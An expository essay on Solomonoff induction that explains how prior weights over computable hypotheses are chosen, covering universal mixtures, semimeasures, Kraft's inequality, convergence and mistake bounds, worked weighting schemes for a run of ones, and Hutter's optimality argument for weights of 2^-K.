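# Choosing prior weights over hypotheses in Solomonoff-style prediction

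## Predicting with a weighted mixture of hypotheses

Solomonoff induction, named after the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), is a mathematical theory of prediction. It considers a sequence of symbols that arrive one at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol given those already seen. Solomonoff proposed taking a weighted average of the forecasts from every prediction rule that a computer program can express. The weights must be chosen before the first symbol arrives, when there is no data to base them on, and people who work on the theory disagree about how to choose them and how much the choice matters.

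Solomonoff circulated the idea in a 1960 technical report and published it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which offers four models of prediction and, as he acknowledges there, few rigorous results. In one model, the probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. According to Gács and Vitányi's obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011), he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that avoided the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework in a 1970 paper with Zvonkin. In 1978 Solomonoff proved the main theorem, which states that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities if some computable probability distribution generates the sequence.

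### The mixture and Bayes' rule

We consider sequences of 0s and 1s. This restriction loses little generality, since one can write any finite alphabet in binary, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that even classification and regression are forms of sequence prediction.

A hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next symbol after any string of earlier symbols. Multiplying these probabilities along a string x gives ν(x), the probability under the hypothesis ν that the sequence begins with x. The probability of the symbol b after x is then ν(xb)/ν(x). The empty string has probability 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x) because a binary sequence that begins with x must continue with 0 or 1. A function that meets both conditions is a measure. The fair coin is the measure that gives 2^-t to every string of length t. A deterministic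 hypothesis, such as "the binary digits of π", gives 1 to every prefix of one sequence and 0 to all other strings. The symbols need not be independent, so the probability of each one may depend on all the symbols before it.

Now give each hypothesis νᵢ on a list a prior weight wᵢ, a positive number, with all the weights together summing to at most 1. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

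and it forecasts in the same way as any single hypothesis does, by the ratio ξ(xb)/ξ(x).

Suppose the list has three hypotheses. At every step, *Fair* gives the symbol 1 a probability of 1/2, *Biased* gives it 3/4, and *Ones* gives it 1. Let their prior weights be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The mixture's probability that the first symbol is 1 is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1 = 11/16. If the first symbol is 1, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave that symbol, then divides the products by their total so that the new weights sum to 1. The products are 4/16, 3/16 and 4/16, so the new weights (the posterior weights) are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

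| Seen so far | *Fair* | *Biased* | *Ones* | Mixture's probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 8/33 | 9/33 | 16/33 | 0.81 |
| 110 | 16/25 | 9/25 | 0 | 0.59 |

*Ones* gains weight with each 1 and falls to zero permanently at the first 0, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. For the same reason, a hypothesis that starts with weight zero never affects the forecast. The ratio ξ(xb)/ξ(x) gives exactly the forecasts in the last column. So the mixture can be seen equivalently as one probability distribution over sequences or as a pool of forecasters whose shares in the joint forecast rise and fall with their record. Sterkenburg (2026) presents both views in *Solomonoff Induction*.

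The prior weights affect the predictions in this example more at some steps than at others. If the weights are instead 1/10, 1/10 and 8/10, the mixture gives a 0 only a 3 per cent chance after two 1s, compared with 19 per cent under the original weights, so the 0 that comes third is much more surprising. That 0 rules out *Ones*, and the two sets of weights then nearly agree, with the new weights giving another 1 a probability of 0.63 and the original weights 0.59. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar point about the general case: the effect of positive priors fades in the long run but can be significant in the short term.

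One more property of the mixture needs a name. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x)

for every string x and every hypothesis on the list. A predictor dominates another when it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The fraction may differ from hypothesis to hypothesis, but it must not shrink as the string grows. In the example *Fair* gives the string 110 a probability of 32/256 and the mixture gives it 25/256, comfortably above the guaranteed half. Bounds on the mixture's errors all come out of this inequality, with the weight setting their size.

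### Programs, self-delimiting codes and description length

One could give three hypotheses a weight of one third each, but equal positive weights on an infinite list would sum to infinity. The weights therefore have to shrink toward zero along the list, and Solomonoff based the rate on the lengths of computer programs.

The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given the right code as input. We can think of it as the programming language in which lengths are measured. A program is a binary string. Giving weight 2^-n to each program of length n fails because there are 2^n strings of length n, so each length contributes a total of 1 and the sum is infinite. Gács and Vitányi note that this problem arose in the 1960 report, which patched it with an extra factor that shrinks geometrically with length.

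The cleaner remedy is to admit only self-delimiting programs. In a self-delimiting set no program is the beginning of another, so a machine that reads bit by bit can tell where the program ends without an end marker. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Adding the string 11 would spoil it, since 110 begins with 11. For any self-delimiting set, Kraft's inequality holds:

the sum of 2^-length over all the programs in the set is at most 1.

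Coin flips show why the weights sum to at most 1. Suppose you toss a fair coin forever and record the results as bits. The chance that the record begins with a given program of length n is 2^-n. The record can't begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which the set doesn't allow. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The weights in the three-hypothesis example are also those that the codewords 0, 10 and 11 would give to *Fair*, *Biased* and *Ones*.

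The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that specifies it on the reference machine. Most authors call it Kolmogorov complexity, after one of its three independent inventors, though for Solomonoff it was a side product of his approach to induction (Vitányi, *A General System for Machine Learning*). For a hypothesis ν, Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, takes K(ν) to be the length of the shortest self-delimiting code for a Turing machine that computes ν. The universal weights are then 2^-K(ν), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. By Kraft's inequality they sum to at most 1, as weights must. Whether there is any other reason to choose these weights is disputed, and K itself depends on the reference machine.

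### Why the hypotheses are semimeasures

We still have to choose which hypotheses to include. All computable measures seem the natural choice. There are only countably many programs, hence only countably many such measures, so in principle we can mix them all.

However, the mixture is not computable. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence on which it fails by computing its probabilities for the two possible symbols at each step and appending one to which it gives at most 1/2. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. Therefore no computable predictor converges to the right forecasts on every computable sequence. For a related reason, no program can list all the computable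 measures without also including things that are not computable measures.

Levin got around the problem by admitting more hypotheses. Sterkenburg motivates this with a parallel from elementary computability theory. No program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, but a program can easily list all programs, including those that run for ever, by writing out every possible set of instructions in order. The analogue for sequences uses monotone machines, which read a stream of input bits and print output bits, both in one direction, and never take back a printed symbol. When the input bits are coin flips, a monotone machine defines a hypothesis ν, where ν(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

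Some monotone machines stop printing. For example, suppose a machine reads a single bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 0s forever; if the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and then computes forever without printing anything more. Its output begins with 1 with probability 1/2 but never begins with 10 or 11, so ν(1) = 1/2 while ν(10) + ν(11) = 0. This ν is a semimeasure rather than a measure, for which the two conditions hold only as inequalities: the empty string has probability at most 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). The shortfall at x is the probability that the machine prints x and then nothing more.

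No program can compute ν(x) in general, because none can decide for every input whether the machine will eventually print more. But a program can approximate ν(x) from below by running the machine on all finite inputs in rotation, a few steps on each. Whenever an input produces x, the program adds that input's share of the coin-flip probability to a running total. The total rises towards ν(x), but we can't tell at any stage how much is still to come. A function that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

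Monotone machines with coin-flip input produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. This correspondence goes back to Levin's framework, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) state it in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adopts their definitions. The empty string needs separate treatment, because every machine's output begins with it, giving it probability 1, while a semimeasure may give it less. Since one can list all monotone machines, one can also list all these semimeasures, with repetitions.

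Hutter's comparison of hypothesis classes shows the benefit of widening the class. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures has a member that dominates every member, whereas no semimeasure that a program can compute to any desired precision dominates even the smaller class of computable measures. Sterkenburg is less enthusiastic about this gain. He regards the semimeasure as primarily a formal necessity, and he points out that ξ(x) is lower semicomputable but the forecasts are not. A forecast is a ratio of two quantities that one can approximate from below, and the ratio can rise or fall as the approximations improve.

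### Two forms of Solomonoff's predictor

The older form works with programs directly. Let U be a universal monotone machine, serving as the reference machine, and let

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p that make U print something beginning with x.

A program p for x is minimal if no shorter beginning of p already makes U print output starting with x. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes explicit that a minimal program need not be the shortest one for x. A long, roundabout program also counts, but it contributes correspondingly little to M(x). U need not halt after printing x, unlike the machine used to define K. For a fixed x, no minimal program is the beginning of another, so the minimal programs are self-delimiting in the sense above, and Kraft's inequality keeps M(x) at or below 1. M(x) is the probability that U prints something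 beginning with x when its input is coin flips. The forecast for a symbol b after x is M(xb)/M(x).

Levin's form is the mixture from the beginning of this section with a much longer list:

ξ(x) = the sum of wᵢνᵢ(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures νᵢ.

The weights wᵢ are all positive, sum to at most 1, and must be lower semicomputable. The resulting mixture is called a universal mixture. Hutter uses the weights 2^-K(ν), but the definition permits others. The 1964 paper contained a tentative, overcomplicated mixture of a similar kind, which combined all computable conditional probabilities. Gács and Vitányi consider that idea vindicated by Levin's theorem that M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

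With either form, the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 because some of the programs that have printed x will print nothing more. This bothered Solomonoff, who kept advocating a rescaling that restores a proper measure and argued about it at length with Levin and with Robert Solovay. According to Hutter, the rescaled predictor keeps its dominance but is no longer lower semicomputable.

In Levin's form somebody writes the weights down. The program sum appears to have none, only programs and their lengths. They are in the machine. To imitate another machine Tᵢ, the universal machine first reads a codeword that identifies Tᵢ and then treats the rest of the input as Tᵢ would. Every program that produces output therefore splits into a codeword and a remainder. Wood and colleagues group the terms of M(x) by codeword. If the codeword for Tᵢ has length ℓᵢ, the factor 2^-ℓᵢ comes out of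 its group, and what remains is the sum of 2^-length over the inputs on which Tᵢ prints x, which is just νᵢ(x). So

M(x) = the sum of 2^-ℓᵢ νᵢ(x) over all monotone machines Tᵢ.

This is a universal mixture with weights 2^-ℓᵢ. If many machines produce the same semimeasure, its total weight is the sum of their weights. Dominance follows directly from these weights, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it in terms of codeword length: M(x) is at least 2^-ℓ times the probability that a machine with a codeword of length ℓ assigns to x. Whoever designs the reference machine sets the prior weights by choosing which machines get short codewords.

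We can also convert a mixture with any permitted weights into a program sum. Each weight is a sum of powers of 1/2, possibly an infinite one. For example, 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, and 1/3 is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on. For each term 2^-k in a hypothesis's weight, we reserve a codeword of length k for that hypothesis. Since all the terms together sum to at most 1, a converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees that we can choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another. A machine that behaves like Tᵢ after reading any codeword reserved for νᵢ is then universal, and its program sum equals the original mixture.

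Earlier authors knew that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues showed more precisely that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors, apart from the value at the empty string, so any universal mixture is the program sum of some reference machine.

The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure is strictly larger than the class of universal mixtures. We can construct a
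counterexample from any dominating semimeasure by halving its values on strings of two or more symbols and giving the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The result still dominates, because the guaranteed fractions are cut in half at worst. But its probabilities for the first symbol sum to exactly 1, which is impossible for a universal mixture because every universal mixture gives some weight to machines that never print anything. More generally, Wood and colleagues show that a universal mixture must leak probability at every string x. The leak is at least a constant times 2^-K(n) times the probability of x, where n is the length of x. This is because for any program that prints x and continues, there is another that runs it and stops after n symbols, using extra bits to specify n.

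The standard proofs of convergence use only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the additional structure of a mixture improves prediction. Their equivalence does settle how much freedom remains in choosing the weights. The definition of the universal predictor admits every lower semicomputable list of positive weights that sums to at most 1, and each such list is the natural one for some programming language. The remaining questions are which weights a predictor should start from and how they affect its forecasts.

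## The view that any positive weights will do

The simplest view is that any positive weights will do. If the hypothesis that generates the sequence is on the list and has positive weight, the mixture's forecasts converge to that hypothesis's forecasts. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem covered his universal predictor. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended the result to any finite or countable list of measures with any positive weights, so the argument doesn't depend on short programs or universal machines. Since the proof relies only on dominance, Sterkenburg finds it unclear what a preference for simplicity adds to the explanation of why Solomonoff's predictors are reliable.

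The view rests partly on the infinite long run, but the proof also puts a finite limit on the mixture's total error over all time. This limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. The limit is about 0.7 for a weight of 1/2 and about 14 for a weight of one in a million. Making the weight 500,000 times smaller therefore makes the limit about 20 times larger.

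### A run of ones

Suppose a sequence begins with an unbroken run of 1s. The list contains the hypothesis "all ones" and, for every k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the hypothesis "k ones, then zeros". We give "all ones" a weight of 1/2 and divide the other half among the possible breaks in one of two ways:

scheme A: "k ones, then zeros" has weight (1/2) × 2^-k

scheme B: "k ones, then zeros" has weight (1/2) × 1/(k(k+1))

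In both schemes the breaks together have weight 1/2. After n ones, every hypothesis with a break before that point has dropped out. The breaks still possible have a total weight of (1/2) × 2^(1-n) in A and (1/2) × 1/n in B, and only the hypothesis with k = n predicts a 0 next. Dividing its weight by all the surviving weight, including the 1/2 on "all ones", gives the mixture's probability that the next symbol is 0:

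A: 2^-n / (1 + 2^(1-n))

B: 1/(n+1)²

| Ones so far | Next symbol is 0, A | Next symbol is 0, B | A 0 ever comes, A | A 0 ever comes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |

All four columns go to zero, so both mixtures converge to correct predictions if the ones never end. But after ten ones, scheme B assigns an immediate break more than eight times the probability that scheme A does.

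### From dominance to the error bound

Let μ be the hypothesis that generates the sequence, with prior weight w. Rearranging the dominance inequality ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x) and taking logarithms gives, for every x that μ can produce,

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Now average the left side over all strings of length n, counting each string with its true probability μ(x). This average is the relative entropy of μ and ξ over n symbols, which we can call Dₙ. No single string exceeds ln(1/w), so the average can't exceed it either:

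Dₙ = the sum of μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) over all strings x of length n ≤ ln(1/w).

Next, the chain rule for relative entropy splits Dₙ over time. The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is a product with one factor per symbol, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If dₜ is the relative entropy of the two forecasts for symbol t alone, then Dₙ is the expected value of d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

Finally, the relative entropy at each step is at least as large as the squared error at that step. With two symbols, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the mixture's. The squared gaps for the two symbols add up to 2(y − z)², and we need

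2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

Both sides are 0 when z = y. If we hold y fixed and move z, the left side changes at the rate 4(z − y) and the right side at the rate (z − y)/(z(1 − z)). Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the right side grows at least as fast as the left as z moves away from y in either direction. For larger alphabets, Hutter reduces the problem to the two-symbol case by separating the symbols to which the mixture gives too much probability from the rest. If some hypotheses are semimeasures, we can assign the missing probability to an extra symbol that never appears, and the inequality still holds.

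Putting the steps together, for every n,

cumulative error over n steps ≤ Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side doesn't depend on n, so the expected total of the squared errors is finite even over an infinite sequence. This is possible only if the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. When the ones never end, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, in both schemes, and the actual cumulative error is 0.21 in A and 0.16 in B.

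The bound also limits how many forecasts can be badly off. A forecast that misses the true probability of a 1 by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the cumulative error, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 50 ln(1/w), however long the sequence. The bound does not determine when they occur. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, contrast the universal mixture with simple models of independent observations, which are typically accurate to within order 1/√n after n observations. No useful statement is available about the universal mixture's accuracy at a particular time.

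Hutter notes that the bound also holds when the true distribution μ is not on the list but is a weighted average of finitely many listed hypotheses. The smallest of their prior weights then replaces w.

### Log loss and merging of opinions

One version of the result needs no true hypothesis at all. Charge a predictor −log2 p bits whenever it gives probability p to the symbol that then appears. The charge is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1024. This is the log loss. Along a string x the charges add up to −log2 of the probability the predictor gives to x as a whole, so dominance gives at once

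log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of νᵢ + log2(1/wᵢ)

for every hypothesis νᵢ on the list and every sequence, including those that no program could generate. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction reliable in all circumstances, and tried to show instead that it succeeds wherever success is possible. The mixture meets a version of that standard, since its loss is within a constant of the loss of the best hypothesis on the list. A stronger guarantee would be that the mixture's forecasts converge on each individual sequence where some listed hypothesis's forecasts do, and that fails.

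Suppose the run does break after 20 ones. The true hypothesis has weight 2^-21 in scheme A and 1/840 in scheme B, so the log-loss bound is 21 bits in A and about 9.7 bits in B. The mixture's loss equals these bounds because the first 0 eliminates every other hypothesis. That 0 accounts for nearly all the loss, 20 bits in A and 8.8 in B.

Scheme B does slightly worse than A on some early breaks. If the break comes after three ones, the loss is 4 bits in A and 4.6 in B. The weights in each scheme sum to 1, so B can give late breaks more weight only by giving other hypotheses less, here the breaks after two, three and four ones. For the same reason, no scheme whose weights sum to 1 can beat another such scheme on every hypothesis. But the gains can be much larger than the losses. B is never more than 0.6 bits worse than A, and for a break after a million ones the loss is about 41 bits in B and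 1,000,001 in A.

The cumulative squared error, however, is about 2.2 in both schemes when the break comes after 20 ones, because the squared gaps at one step never add up to more than 2, no matter how confident the wrong forecast was. Someone who cares only about squared error could reasonably be indifferent between A and B here, but someone betting at the mixture's odds would have reason to care which is used.

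The argument for indifference seems strongest when it rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, from which Sterkenburg derives the convergence of mixtures. Suppose that ξ gives positive probability to every event to which μ gives positive probability. Then, with μ-probability 1, their probabilities given the past converge for all events simultaneously, including events that concern the whole infinite future. This is called merging of opinions. Any mixture that gives μ positive weight meets the condition, so the theorem applies whatever the size of that weight.

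The last two columns of the table illustrate merging with the probability that a 0 ever comes. After ten ones, this probability is still 9 per cent in B, compared with 0.2 per cent in A, but both go to zero if the ones continue. The theorem also applies to two people who put different positive weights on the same list of measures. Each of them assigns probability 1 to their forecasts eventually agreeing.

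### Counting mistakes

Sometimes a predictor has to name the next symbol instead of giving a probability. Suppose every hypothesis on the list is deterministic, and the predictor names the symbol that has more of the surviving weight behind it. If it is wrong, all the hypotheses that predicted the named symbol drop out, and they held at least half of the surviving weight. The total was at most 1 to begin with, so after m mistakes at most 2^-m is left. The true hypothesis is still there with its full prior weight w, so w ≤ 2^-m, which means that

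number of mistakes ≤ log2(1/w).

The argument still holds when other hypotheses are stochastic, as long as the true one is deterministic. When the mixture makes a mistake, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore cuts ξ(x) by at least half, but by dominance ξ(x) never falls below w.

The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose the hypotheses are all 2^m sequences that begin with some string of m bits and continue with zeros, each with weight 2^-m. Whatever the predictor does, one of these sequences differs from its prediction at each of the first m steps, so it makes m mistakes on that sequence. Hutter mentions a combinatorial argument to the same effect. In other cases, the predictor makes far fewer mistakes than the bound allows. If the run of ones breaks after 20 ones, it makes one mistake in either scheme, although the bound is 21 in A and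 9 in B.

When the sequence is noisy, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. Let E be the expected number over n steps for a predictor that knows μ and always names the more probable symbol, and let H = ln(1/w). Hutter proves that a predictor that always names the symbol the mixture makes more probable has an expected number of mistakes of at most

E + H + √(4EH + H²).

In the deterministic case E is 0 and the bound becomes 2 ln(1/w), slightly weaker than the halving bound. The square root comes from sequences that are close to fair coin tosses. The two predictors predict different symbols only when the true probability and the mixture's lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If the more likely symbol has probability 1/2 + a, predicting the other one adds 2a to the expected number of mistakes, while the relative entropy at that step only has to be at least 2a². When a is small, a fixed total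 relative entropy allows many such steps.

For example, suppose the sequence records independent tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4. In 1,000 tosses, the informed predictor makes 250 mistakes on average. The bound on the excess is about 90 if the true hypothesis has weight 2^-10 and about 132 if it has weight 2^-20. In 100,000 tosses, the informed predictor makes 25,000 mistakes on average, and the excess is at most about 840 with weight 2^-10. For that weight, the bound on the excess per toss therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.008.

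The squared-error bound alone doesn't imply any of this. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter considers a case where the informed predictor's chance of a mistake at step n falls like 1/n² and the mixture's like 1/n. The informed predictor would then make finitely many mistakes and the mixture infinitely many. The squared-error bound allows this, but Hutter's theorems rule it out.

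He also works through a game that gives an idea of how large the constants are. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed, and uses a fixed rule to choose which to throw. Each round costs the player $3, and a correct guess of the colour returns $5. A player who knows the rule is right two times in three and gains 33 cents a round on average. For a player who follows the mixture's choice, the bound guarantees an expected profit after roughly 330 × ln(1/w) rounds, or 229 rounds for each bit of log2(1/w).

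We can turn this game into a noisy version of the run of ones. If the dealer throws the mostly white die for 20 rounds and the mostly black one from then on, the guarantee starts after about 4,800 rounds with the weights from scheme A and 2,200 with those from scheme B. Hutter points out that the real turning point may come earlier, and there is good reason to expect that here. In a noisy game, hypotheses that put the switch a few rounds too early or too late forecast almost as well as the true one, so their weight also helps the mixture.

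### Weights as a statement of assumptions

Convergence is one reason to let people choose their own weights. The subjectivist tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage offers another. Sterkenburg calls this tradition the establishment view among Bayesians and illustrates it with the philosophers Colin Howson and Simon Huttegger. On this view, rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't dictate where they start. (Howson, unlike Huttegger, doesn't count updating by Bayes' rule as a core principle.) The prior expresses the person's inductive assumptions, which nothing can justify absolutely.

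In scheme A, a run that will eventually end has a probability of 1/2 of ending at the next symbol, however long it has lasted. In scheme B, that probability is 1/(n+1) after n ones, so the longer a run has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Scheme A might suit someone watching a component that fails at random at a known rate, and scheme B might suit someone who has no idea of the timescale. A single sequence provides little evidence about which scheme was right, since a run ends only once.

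Under the convergence argument, any positive weights will do because the data eventually make the choice unimportant. The subjectivist allows the same freedom for almost the opposite reason, that the weights express everything a person assumes about the problem. Howson adds that these assumptions have to be restrictive, so they suit some circumstances and not others, and no prior is universal. Sterkenburg sees the same lesson in the "no free lunch" results of machine learning, according to which every learning algorithm needs a bias that helps on some problems and hurts on others. He advises thinking hard about which bias a method has or should have, because universal reliability gives no guidance about which predictors do better in the short term. He also cites de Canson (2025), who questions the establishment view's historical pedigree and its success.

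### When ln(1/w) exceeds all the data

The convergence argument is limited because its error bound, ln(1/w), can be larger than the amount of data anyone will ever have. The squared gaps at one step add up to at most 2, so a bound of 2n or more is no restriction over n observations. For any n, all but finitely many hypotheses on an infinite list have weights so small that ln(1/w) exceeds 2n, and for those hypotheses the theorem does not limit the error within the first n observations.

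A mixture can forecast well even when its bound is empty, as the single mistake at the end of the run of ones shows. But positive weights can also produce very bad forecasts. For example, we can add a fair coin to the list, divide every weight in scheme A by 2^999, and give the coin the rest. "All ones" then has a weight of 2^-1000. Each 1 halves the coin's weight relative to "all ones", so after 500 ones in a row the coin still has practically all the weight, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability barely above 1/2. The forecasts change only after about 1,000 ones. By then the cumulative error has reached about 500, not far below the bound of 693. This mixture satisfies every theorem in this section. I think it refutes the claim that any positive weights will do, if "will do" means that the forecasts are sensible within a lifetime's data.

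Chernov and colleagues reply to a milder form of the complaint. Someone who has already seen some data typically doesn't care about past errors, so the bound should cover only future ones. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 256³ colours, with each picture counted as a single symbol. The standard bound on the number of errors is the picture's description length, about 6.3 million bits, but any reasonable predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times.

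They prove a bound that fits this intuition for the universal weights 2^-K. After a string x, the expected error still to come is at most

(K(μ given x) + K(length of x)) × ln 2, plus a constant,

where K(μ given x) is the description length of μ when the program has x as an input. Once the first picture has appeared, x contains all the information about μ. Both terms are then small, and the remaining error is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the picture.

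Much of the example's force comes from the size of its symbols, since the first picture delivers 6.3 million bits at once. In a binary sequence each symbol can deliver at most one bit, as Chernov and colleagues acknowledge. If the same random picture arrived bit by bit, the predictor would have to see all of it once, guessing wrong about half the time, before the new bound became small.

Some term like K(length of x) is necessary. Suppose l identical symbols have appeared and the other symbol comes next. The length of x specifies where the break is, so K(μ given x) is only a constant. Yet Chernov and colleagues show that the universal mixture gives the break a probability of at most about 2^-K(l), so the loss on that symbol alone is about K(l) bits or more. K(l) is at most 2 log2(l) plus a constant, so the loss grows more like scheme B's than scheme A's.

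A second theorem replaces the length of x with log2(M(x)/μ(x)), which measures how untypical x is of μ. It also needs a modified description length that stops the program from using the point where x ends as information. For a sequence that endlessly repeats n zeros and a one, the first theorem gives a bound of about K(n) after the first block, and the second gives a much smaller bound of about K(K(n)). Both theorems allow bad forecasts after an untypical past. For any computable μ that gives every string positive probability, there is a computable sequence along which the error still to come grows without limit. Such pasts are improbable under μ, so they contribute little to the original bound, which is an average.

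Chernov and colleagues derive a simpler result for arbitrary weights in their discussion. After the string x, the posterior weight w(x) = wμ(x)/ξ(x) replaces the prior weight, and the same proof shows that the expected future error is at most ln(1/w(x)). If the truth is "all ones", the bound starts at 0.69 and falls after ten ones to 0.002 in A and 0.095 in B. If the truth is a break after 20 ones, the first ten ones lower the bound only slightly, from 21 to 20 bits in A and from 9.7 to 8.9 bits in B, because they fit "all ones" equally well.

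In the mixture dominated by the coin, 500 ones lower the bound only from 693 to 347. Chernov and colleagues leave open whether general mixtures have bounds as informative as those for the universal weights. With arbitrary weights, how soon a predictor expects the same picture again depends on the weight of the hypothesis "this picture for ever" relative to all other hypotheses that begin with that picture.

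## The view that weights should fall with description length

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's cumulative error is at most ln(1/w). Ideally every hypothesis would have a large weight, but the weights must sum to at most 1, so most must be small. Solomonoff's universal weights, 2^-K, halve with every extra bit of description length K. Hutter argues in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that these weights are the best compromise, because no other weighting with a short definition improves the error bounds by more than a constant.

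### Why the weights have to shrink

The weights must approach zero along an infinite list of hypotheses, since otherwise their sum would be infinite. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so only finitely many hypotheses have descriptions that short, and the weights therefore also approach zero as description length grows. In this weak sense, every positive weighting eventually favours simple hypotheses over complex ones.

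The requirement that the weights have a finite sum doesn't imply that they should be 2^-K. The weights approach zero in whatever order we list the hypotheses, so the same argument would support a preference for those that come early in some arbitrary numbering. It also doesn't determine how fast the weights fall, since 1/(i(i+1)), 2^-i and 2^-(2^i) all have a finite sum. Nor does it require any particular hypothesis to have a small weight. One with a million-bit description can have a weight of 1/2 if the others share the rest.

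Weights on a finite list don't have to shrink, but equal weights can still prevent learning, as they did for the 2^m equally weighted sequences in the previous section. Hutter gives a noisy version with one hypothesis for each string of n bits, which gives each bit of its string a probability slightly above 1/2. With equal weights, the mixture gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 for all n steps. Every predictor makes an expected n/2 mistakes when we average over all 2^n hypotheses, so no other predictor does better on average. A predictor can gain from experience only if it favours some patterns before the data arrive, and the case for 2^-K is about which patterns to favour.

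### Hutter's optimality theorem

Let v be any weighting, giving each hypothesis h a positive weight v(h), with a total of at most 1. Suppose that a program can approximate v from below, and let K(v) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that does so. Then for every hypothesis h,

K(h) ≤ log2(1/v(h)) + K(v) + constant.

The constant depends on the reference machine, but not on h or v. Strictly, K(h) here is the description length of h's number in a fixed list of all the hypotheses. Hutter takes the inequality from Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. We can see why it holds by turning the weights into codewords.

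We run the program that approximates v, and whenever the approximation to v(h) first exceeds 2^-k, we reserve a codeword of length k + 1 for h. If v(h) is 0.3, for example, the approximation eventually exceeds 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so h receives codewords of lengths 3, 4, 5 and so on. These use up 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4 of the total of 1 that Kraft's inequality allows. In general the codewords for h use up less than v(h), so the codewords for all the hypotheses together never exceed the total, and we can choose them one by one as we go. The shortest codeword for h is at most 2 bits longer than log2(1/v(h)). A program for h consists of the K(v)-bit description of v, fixed instructions to repeat the construction until it reaches this codeword, and the codeword itself.

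With universal weights, the bound on the cumulative error is K(h) × ln 2. By the inequality, this exceeds the bound for v by at most K(v) × ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter considers only weightings with short programs, so K(v) is also at most a constant. He concludes that the universal weights give the smallest bound for every hypothesis, up to an additive constant.

For a run of ones, scheme A, whose weights halve at each step, was slightly better for some early breaks, and scheme B, whose weights fall roughly as 1/k², was far better for late ones. Both schemes have one-line definitions, so the universal weights come within a constant number of bits of whichever is better for each k. But that constant may well exceed the 0.6 bits by which A beat B, so the gain comes from late breaks.

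No computable weighting is optimal in this way. Given computable weights v, a program can go through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time searching the list for an unused hypothesis whose weight is at most 4^-n and giving it a weight of 2^-n. The new weighting is also computable, its program is only slightly longer than the one for v, and it exceeds v by a factor of at least 2^n on the n-th hypothesis found. The construction fails for the universal weights because K is not computable, so no program can carry out the search. An optimal weighting therefore exists only if we allow weights that a program can approximate from below but not compute.

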